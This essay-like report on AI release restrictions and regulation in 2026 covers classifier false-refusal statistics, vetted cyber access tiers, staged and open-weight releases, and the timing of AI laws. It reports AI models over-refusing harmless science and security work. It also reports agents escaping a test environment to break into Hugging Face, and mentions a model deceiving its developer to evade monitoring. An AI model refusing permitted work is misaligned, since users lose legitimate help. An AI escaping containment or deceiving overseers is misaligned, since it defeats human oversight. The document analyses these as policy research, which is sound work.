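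### How well do the filters work?

The most detailed published figures are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which learn from examples that an AI model generates using written rules about what to allow and forbid. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for both.

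| | First generation (2025) | Second generation (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests refused out of 10 million | 38,000 | 5,000 |

In automated tests, the first generation reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused far more requests than the version in the table, so this result doesn't show that the later version, with its 0.38% false-alarm rate, is equally hard to beat. Anthropic later reported that one participant in a bug bounty, a contest with prizes for breaking the system, found a universal jailbreak.

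The second generation works in two stages. The first screens every conversation with a check of the main model's internal activity, which uses very little compute. Only suspicious conversations go to the second stage, a more powerful classifier that reads the question and answer together. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In an intermediate version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage.

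*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of human testing of the final system. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. A system of the earlier design had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would expect to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The large fall in false alarms is therefore better established than the improvement in protection. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

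These are Anthropic's own tests, and they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Still, they show that a developer can reduce false alarms without letting more dangers through by improving the filter instead of changing how strict it is. Spending money on that improvement may achieve more than a long debate about where to set the threshold.

### Who gets the false alarms?

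The false-alarm rate can be 0.05% across all users but much higher among biologists or security engineers, whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is meant to catch. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to engage with toxin sequences and harmless biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. The small difference on toxins could be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is too large for that. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing.

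Even Opus 4.8's false refusal rate would be a problem in a laboratory where one sequence in 1,000 is a toxin, because the model would refuse about 86 harmless sequences for every toxin. A refusal also doesn't prove that the model detected the danger.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately accepted more false alarms. It blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch. When the filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions never switched models.

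The effect could be much greater for scientists. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports an independent test in which Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, moving it from second place to 94th. The safeguards removed much of the model's usefulness in science, though the average user would hardly have noticed.

Anthropic has since relaxed some of these filters. In August, it narrowed the biology filter so that it blocks many fewer harmless requests. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the model's cyber filters cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

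Starting strict and loosening later makes sense when the harm could be irreversible and the company can change the setting at any time. It also relies on the company learning about both false alarms and missed dangers. Users complain about false alarms every day, but a missed danger may stay unknown until someone uses a model's answer in an attack. Over time, the complaints could push a company to loosen its filters too far.

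Users can only complain about restrictions they know about. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had hidden Fable 5's safeguards against use in frontier AI development. After criticism from researchers, the company apologized and made the safeguards visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the filters.

### Letting verified users do more

Whether a request is harmful can depend on who sends it. A security engineer might ask for a working attack to test an employer's network, and a criminal might ask for the same thing. If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a filter should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Suppose 1% of the unverified people who ask for such an attack are criminals. The filter should then block this request from all unverified users, but if vetting reduces the share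 of criminals to 0.01%, it should let vetted users through.

Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its general models block most cyber work, and it offers vetted defenders three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5, which attempted realistic multistage cyber operations 50 times at each setting.

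| Access | Who can apply | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers, some individual researchers | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organizations that test systems with permission | 0 | 34 |

A third level, for testing power grids, flight systems and the like, has the fewest restrictions. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for this level.

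Vetting takes a few days for the first level and possibly a few weeks for the second, which individual researchers can't join. Anthropic limits the two higher levels to 75 and 25 users by default and warns that the filters may still block permitted work. Vetting can also fail if an approved employee turns criminal or someone steals an approved account. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse.

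### From GPT-2 to Astra

A developer can also release a model in stages. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had trained and published their own copy. In hindsight, GPT-2 was harmless enough to release at once, but OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that, and the delay did little harm.

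The staged releases of 2026 concern models that can find and exploit serious software flaws. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, then added 150 more in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The new members included power, water and healthcare companies.

Later that month, Anthropic needed the US government's permission to restore some organizations' access to Mythos (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to users approved by the Trump administration. It also reports criticism that such limits could harm innovation and competition.

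When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, most users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while Axios reported that OpenAI would reserve the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Google was stricter with Gemini 4 Argon, which went only to vetted cybersecurity experts at first, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

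### Do defenders gain time?

The main argument for restricted release is that it lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing members used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have critical or high severity ratings.

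These figures suggest that early access was very useful, but they come from Anthropic and count flaws found, not flaws fixed. They also don't show how many flaws defenders would have found after a general release.

Most defenders were not among the roughly 200 organizations. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes running into Anthropic's new cyber filters in April, when Mythos was available only to organizations the company had picked. Helton writes that AI agents greatly speed up the work of authorized security testers, so blocking the testers' requests slows defence. The later verification programme partly addresses this complaint, since smaller firms and individual researchers can now apply.

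How much a restricted release hurts the defenders it excludes depends on when attackers get comparable tools. If a company releases a model to everyone at once, attackers and ordinary defenders start on the same day. If it gives the model only to chosen organizations for the first six months, and attackers have nothing comparable during that time, those organizations get a six-month head start and ordinary defenders still start on the same day as attackers. The excluded defenders miss the head start, but they are no worse off than under an immediate release. They are worse off if attackers steal the model, get past its filters or find an equally good rival model while the restriction is in force.

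The value of the head start also depends on its length. Suppose the chosen organizations are responsible for 60% of all serious flaws and each month fix 15% of those they have left. They would remove 23% of all serious flaws in three months, 37% in six and 51% in a year.

Open-weight models limit how long the head start can last. A model's weights are the files of numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. Once an open-weight model can find the same flaws, restricting the original model protects very little. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, but Westover's 2026 estimate that America leads China by several months suggests a similar gap, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.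 Both are rough guides to hacking ability, since a model can trail the leaders in general ability and still match them at one dangerous task. On these estimates, restricted access gives defenders only months to install fixes.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could relax Fable 5's filters in August because it runs the model on its own servers, and it could tighten them again just as easily. A developer that publishes weights gives up both options. It can stop offering the files, but it can't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

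Published weights can't be withdrawn, so releasing a dangerous model this way does much more harm. Suppose the model does the same amount of damage every month, its developer notices after three months, and it would stay useful to attackers for 24 months if it weren't withdrawn. Withdrawing a hosted model limits the damage to three months, while publishing the weights leads to eight times as much. For the same benefit, the developer should therefore publish weights only if the probability of danger is at most an eighth of what it would accept for a hosted release.

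Open weights also have benefits that a hosted service lacks. Companies can adapt the model and keep their data on their own machines, and a small security team can use it without anyone's approval. For a model that adds little danger beyond what is already public, these benefits can easily outweigh the loss of control.

DeepSeek, which is known for its open-weight models, adopted a policy in December 2026 that makes roughly this distinction. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers:

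- A model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model can go out.
- One that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
- At the global frontier, DeepSeek won't publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below its red lines.

The company judges each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. It tests models it may release for download without the filters of its online service, because the downloaded files may not include them (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). A model approved for the online service therefore isn't automatically approved for download.

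If other makers of open-weight models adopted similar rules, defenders could get a longer head start. But DeepSeek's lowest tier depends on what others have already published, so a careless release by another developer would loosen it, as with OpenAI's competitor clause.

### Releasing first

Competition can push companies to release models before they are ready. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models this as a contest between two firms. The preprint is not peer-reviewed, and Qi labels it "preliminary and incomplete".

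Each firm chooses when to release its model. Quality $q$ improves steadily with development time, but more slowly as time passes, and a better model does less harm. The firm that releases first gets a share $\alpha$ of the market, which is more than half. Firms discount later profits at rate $r$ and ignore the harm to others. Neither can afford to wait beyond the time $t^*$ at which going first pays as much as letting the rival go first and then releasing at the best time for a follower, $t_M$:

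$$\alpha\,e^{-rt^*}v(q(t^*)) = (1-\alpha)\,e^{-rt_M}v(q(t_M))$$

where $v(q)$ is what customers will pay for quality $q$. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm gets 70% of the market. Both firms release when quality has reached only 32% of its maximum. A single firm without a rival would wait until 91%, and the best point for society is 93%. Almost all of the haste in this example therefore comes from rivalry, and very little from ignoring the harm.

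A tax equal to the harm raises quality at release to 54%. It makes firms pay for the damage but doesn't remove the reward for being first. A minimum quality standard can achieve the best quality at release if the regulator knows where to set it and can measure quality. If the standard is too high, firms release too late.

Qi's proof doesn't support the paper's most striking claim, that a compulsory wait between announcing a model and releasing it makes models worse. Qi argues that because firms must stop improving a model once they announce it, a wait leads them to announce earlier to keep their place in the race. But a wait of the same length reduces the profits of going first and going second by the same factor, which leaves each firm's best announcement date unchanged. In Qi's equations, firms would therefore announce the same model on the same date and release it later, so the paper is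 not good evidence against waiting periods.

The assumption that better models do less harm also limits how far the paper applies to Mythos or Astra. That assumption fits an unreliable chatbot that more testing would improve. A model that is better at finding software flaws can be more dangerous if misused, so more development might increase the harm.

Qi also finds that releasing to a few users first is more valuable when the harm is more uncertain, and that companies do this less when the reward for being first is bigger. The evidence from 2026 is mixed on the second point. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization, and released GPT-6.2 nearly two months later. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the new version came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

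## Have AI laws come too early or too late?

Companies chose most of the release limits of 2026 themselves or accepted them at the US government's request. Few binding laws covered frontier models at the time, although legislators had been working on AI since 2021.

| Law | Written | What changed before it applied | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2021–2024 | Technical standards came late | Applies from December 2027 and August 2028 |
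| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2022–2024 | Models began to reason at length and act as agents | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| China's deep synthesis rules | 2022 | ChatGPT appeared | In force, with further rules since August 2023 |
| Colorado's AI Act | 2024 | Companies and the federal government fought it | Never applied; a weaker law replaced it |
| California's SB 1047 | 2024 | – | Never became law |
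| California's SB 53 | 2025 | Little | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2025 | The governor negotiated amendments | Applies from January 2027 |

### Postponed in Brussels, replaced in Colorado

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added duties for general-purpose models. Leicht's July 2025 post *A Moving Target* describes how the technology then changed again. The new duties depended on how much compute went into training a model, and many applied before release. But companies had begun to get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each answer, and they kept updating models after release. A code of practice had to update the rules to reflect these changes.

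In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, or by a year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had asked for a delay because the standards that tell companies how to comply weren't finished and many countries hadn't set up their regulators. That suggests the original dates were too early, but it is weak evidence that the duties were wrong. The dates and the duties could both be wrong, though, if a standard is late because nobody knows how to test for what the law requires.

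Colorado's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version relies mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC says the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled. The delay gave opponents more time to win a weaker law, and the European duties could also be weakened before they apply.

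For frontier models, the more important European date was 2 August 2026, which the EU did not postpone. On that day the Commission gained full power to investigate AI companies, order changes and impose fines (Hendrix, 2026, *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face about three weeks earlier.

Having those powers a month sooner might not have helped. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the research group Institute for Law & AI, examines the break-in. The Act was in place before the incident, but legislators wrote its definition of a "serious incident" for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the duties for models. The definition covers deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only the last of these could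 plausibly fit the break-in.

### China's second attempt

On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, China published rules on "deep synthesis", its term for content that AI generates or alters. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) treats them as an example of rules that quickly became outdated. They required labels on synthetic content, among other things, but didn't address the effects of millions of people using chatbots. Even their vocabulary soon went out of date, and new measures that took effect in August 2023 used the term "generative AI".

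China's first set of rules was incomplete but not quite obsolete, because the 2023 measures still refer providers to it for labelling images and video. China filled the gap in less than nine months, while the EU needed 32 months from ChatGPT's release to its first duties on general-purpose models. An early rule does less damage where a government can correct it as quickly as China did. However, China's internet regulator can issue rules without waiting for a parliament, which also makes it easier to impose a bad rule in the first place.

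### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

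Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report shaped SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and follow them, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require audits or a way to shut a model down. SB 53 still uses a compute threshold, which Leicht thought would have made it hard to classify newer models under SB 1047. But a badly placed threshold does less harm under SB 53, because the law mainly requires developers to publish information.

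New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, will remain the standard companies must meet.

SB 53 was in force when the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it didn't prevent the attack. Its definition of a reportable incident, as passed in 2025, also doesn't fit the attack well, because most of it concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition can also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which is closer to what happened. It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have done better. Its auditors might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, or they might have checked only that the company had a written plan.

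### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 as premature. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay from 2024, he argued that California needed to act at once only if three things were all true:

1. AI models would jump from causing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models would be out of control, because someone published the weights, a company guarded its own model badly, or a hostile group built one.
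3. Governments would stay indifferent while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the first believable, doubted the second and rejected the third. During the pandemic, the federal government had taken control of much of daily life within weeks, and he thought existing emergency powers would even let it seize an AI lab's computers. Evidence of danger would therefore bring federal action. A law based on that evidence would also fit the danger better than one based on guesses.

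Alarm looks unlikely to be justified because all three conditions on this list must hold together. But waiting is also safe only if the evidence appears before the harm, officials recognize it, Congress agrees on a remedy, and the remedy takes effect in time. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, waiting would work only 41% of the time.

A year later, Ball gave a different reason for caution in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He worried that early rules would lock in "some suboptimal dynamic". For example, a law written to prevent rogue AI could weaken open-weight developers and leave a few giant companies with too much power. He now argued that acting too soon does a lot of harm, because a bad rule tends to last. His earlier argument had been that waiting does little harm. He made an exception for small steps, and by then he supported SB 53. Wiblin, who interviewed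 him, attributes the change to the new abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

So far, AI laws haven't stayed fixed enough to support the fear of lock-in. Colorado dropped its law before using it, China added to its rules within a year, and the EU moved its dates. But lock-in may take longer to appear, and it can be hard to notice. The EU's definition of a serious incident, for example, survived three years of negotiations in which legislators rewrote much of the rest of the law.

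### Quick orders, slow laws

The US government moved even faster than Ball had predicted. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls this a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach, and links an earlier draft of the order to alarm over Anthropic's Mythos. Ten days later, the administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic switched both off for everyone, less than a week after Fable became widely available. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (Associated Press, 2026) called the directive the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

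All this happened a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, so officials were reacting to what the models could do rather than to an accident. That supports Ball's belief that frightening capabilities would be enough to prompt action.

The action was not the well-aimed law he had hoped for. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in calling the evidence thin, and it was already suing the government over a separate dispute with the Pentagon. But Noble and McSherry (2026) make a similar complaint in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, calling the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best.

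Ball, one of the critics, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary order had created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. Willison (2026) quotes his argument that a lab earns its best margins on a new model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay leaves it less time to recover its spending. Ball had his own interest by then, since Page reports that he was joining OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 was under similar limits.

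The July break-in, one of several failures that summer, tested another part of Ball's argument. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute have all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. In 2024, Ball had trusted companies to control models they ran on their own servers, because they could watch for customers who misused them. In the Hugging Face case, the agents broke out of the company's own test, with no malicious customer involved. His second condition has therefore partly been met, in a way he hadn't considered.

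Ball's first condition has not been met. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the labs have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Harm has grown in steps so far, which has given governments the warning that Ball expected.

They have done little with it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes September's voluntary White House accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards what Trump called "self-policing". In October, Trump set up a task force that will consider, among other things, whether labs should have to tell the government about security breaches. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports a deadline of 120 days, so the task force's answer is due around the start of February 2027, more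 than six months after the break-in.

Congress has been slower still. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain (2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). House Democrats have asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, but the request is not binding.

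An incident can draw attention without settling what people should do. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, didn't call for a new regulator. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyber laws are probably enough.

### What the new Congress could pass

The November elections may matter more than the incidents did. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and hold the Senate by 56 to 44. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined two issues, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may not care about frontier safety.

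Even if every Democrat voted for a safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every member voted. According to National Law Review, comprehensive legislation may not be able to pass until after the 2028 election unless there is a major incident.

Ball allowed governments up to 18 months to respond, and only five have passed since the July break-in, so it is too early to say that he was wrong about Congress. But even a fairly quick law could miss his deadline. California's SB 53 took about a year from its introduction to the day it applied, and New York's RAISE Act will have taken 22 months. A federal bill introduced in January 2027 would apply in January 2028 at California's pace, 18 months after the break-in, and in November 2028 at New York's. If time horizons keep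 doubling every four months, they will have grown about 23-fold since the break-in by the first date and 128-fold by the second.

Phil Aroneanu, who leads a campaign to halt frontier AI development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good laws. His plan depends on somebody imposing the pause before Congress acts.

The evidence so far suggests that Ball was right that the government wouldn't stay indifferent, but too optimistic about what it would do. An executive with no law to work from can act within days, but it can change direction just as quickly, and companies can't predict what it will demand. American policy swung a long way in under four months, from the June directive to the September accord.

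### Stopping the states from acting first

Some opponents of early regulation did more than urge lawmakers to wait. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI, and their first proposal was for a ten-year ban. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, though Leicht thinks the fight was closer than the vote suggests.

Supporters of the ban had good reason to worry that a company operating nationally might have to follow dozens of different state laws. State legislators introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, by Neuillé's count. Ball also wanted federal rules to override state ones, and published a proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted* (2025).

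But the ban would have prevented states from acting on new evidence for a decade. Leicht opposed it for this reason, although he thought nobody yet knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. The ten-year version would probably have blocked SB 53, leaving the United States with no binding safety law for frontier developers when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

The administration has kept trying to override state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge these laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast points out that neither is a statute, and EPIC disputes that a president or an agency can cancel state law.

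LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that supporters of a new federal ban on state AI laws would need Democratic votes in the Senate, so they would have to combine the ban with substantive federal rules. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft along those lines. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

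Trahan now wants the federal rules to be a minimum, so that stricter state laws would stay in force. Obernolte hasn't agreed, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

If Congress writes rules that are too weak, states can make up for it under Trahan's version but would have to wait under the original version. Her version also leaves overly strict state rules in place, while the original overrides them. Hers is safer for anyone who thinks Congress will probably do too little, but it may be harder to pass, since it gives Republicans less reason to supply the votes she needs.

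### Did early bills waste the opportunity or create it?

Political scientists call a short period when a new policy has a chance of passing a "policy window". Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that ChatGPT opened one for AI safety and that campaigners tried to pass too much while it was open. SB 1047 failed, and President Biden's order on AI safety was in danger after Trump's election. The AI Act passed, but used up a lot of goodwill.

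Leicht describes several problems with asking for strict rules too early. To justify such rules, campaigners had to describe dangers that didn't exist yet, and some of those warnings now look exaggerated. He gives the example of AI helping people to create pathogens, which some policymakers took to be more urgent than the later evidence suggested. Such rules also bring paperwork and restrictions immediately, while their benefits come later and may be invisible. Each failed bill also leaves behind opponents who know each other and have practised their arguments.

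He would have focused on institutions during that window instead. Governments in Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes with little resistance, and these could build expertise and credibility for later. He accepts that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, because there would be no second window.

The opposing case is that the early bills made the later ones possible. The veto of SB 1047 led to the expert report, which led to SB 53, which in turn led to the final form of New York's law. Anthropic's draft for a federal law also borrows language from California, according to Baker Botts. A strict bill can make the next one look moderate, and the people who worked on it already know what objections to expect.

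Much of what has happened since 2024 fits this account better than Leicht's. He expected SB 1047's opponents to be more effective the next time, but SB 53 became law within a year of that bill's veto. In *A Moving Target*, he argued that politicians have little reason to champion modest measures, but Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. The early warnings have not obviously tired the public either. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

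Still, a sequence of bills doesn't prove that the first one caused the rest. Models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2025, and according to Wiblin, those improvements won Ball over to SB 53. Legislators might have written a similar law without SB 1047. Leicht's warning about organized opposition also came true in Washington, where the attempt to ban state laws began within months of his essay. The early bills seem to have helped California pass a narrow law, but they may have encouraged the campaign to override it.

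Institutions turned out to be less secure than Leicht hoped. In June 2025, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name. The institute still outlasted Biden's order on AI safety.

### What have the laws changed?

Neither Ball nor Leicht cites measurements of how an AI law affected safety, investment or product launches. Neuillé writes that the large number of state bills creates uncertainty for developers without necessarily making consumers safer, but gives no figures for either.

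For several of these laws, the only effect that can be measured so far is what companies do to prepare. New York's law and the European high-risk duties don't apply yet, and Colorado's original law never did. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and the Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models four months ago.

The effect of AI laws on product launches is hard to separate from other causes. Critics of European regulation often mention that in 2024 Meta kept some new models out of the EU and Apple delayed AI features there, but Meta's complaint was mainly about data protection law and Apple's about competition law. In the United States, the clearest case is Fable 5, which went offline within hours of the government's directive. That directive was an export control order, so the case is an example of what an improvised restriction can do but provides little evidence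 about the effects of legislation.

One of the few careful measurements of an AI restriction's effects comes from Italy, where the data protection regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy began using tools to get around the block. The sudden restriction was therefore very disruptive at first, but people adapted within days. A month-long block of one chatbot is weak evidence about the effects of a permanent law on frontier safety, which would not affect most users' access.

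The effect on safety practice is just as uncertain. SB 53 makes large developers publish safety policies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before it existed. The law adds a penalty for breaking them. A company can still rewrite its policy if it publishes and explains the change. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

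## What does regulation outside AI show?

AI laws are too new for anyone to know what they prevent or cost. Other kinds of regulation have longer records, and researchers have tried to estimate the effects of rules that were too strict, too lax, rushed or late. Some of these estimates are much less reliable than they look, and some of the cases have little in common with AI.

### How strict should drug approval be?

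Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. The company usually does this by comparing patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo. A useless drug can look effective by luck, and the conventional standard allows a 2.5% chance of this, whatever the disease. Under a stricter standard, the FDA would approve fewer useless drugs but would also reject more drugs that work, unless the trials were larger.

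Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which approval threshold would do the least harm for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, while rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. To compare these harms, they scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1 using deaths and years lived with disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of medical treatment average 0.07. They also counted the harm done during the trial, either to the patients in it if the drug is useless or to everyone waiting for the drug if it is effective.

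Let $k$ be the harm of rejecting an effective drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one, multiplied by the odds that the drug works. Let $d$ be the average result of a trial of an effective drug, measured in standard errors above the placebo group. The FDA does the least harm if it approves drugs whose result is above

$$\lambda = \frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln k}{d}$$

If both errors are equally bad and equally likely to arise, $k$ is 1 and the bar is halfway between the average results of useless and effective drugs. For pancreatic cancer, $k$ is about 10 and $d$ is about 2.8, which puts the bar at about 0.6 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. A useless drug then has a 28% chance of approval.

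| Disease | Severity | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1.2% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1.3% | 1,300 |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% | 1.6% | 1,724 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2,414 |
| Conventional trial, any disease | – | 2.5% | 15% | 1,150 |

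By this calculation, the 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. But those five, which include diabetes and breast cancer, account for about three quarters of all cases. Whether the FDA is too strict overall therefore depends on whether one counts diseases or patients.

For pancreatic cancer, the best trial is slightly smaller than a conventional one. Using it, regulators would approve 11 times as many ineffective drugs but reject far fewer effective ones, which would cut the average harm from wrong decisions by about three quarters. For prostate cancer, the best trial is twice as large as a conventional one and reduces both kinds of error, so better evidence can achieve more than a different threshold, as with Anthropic's filters.

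The *Journal of Econometrics* version (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. UCLA Anderson Review describes another model, in which the best threshold for HIV drugs is 6.3%, more than twice the figure in the table.

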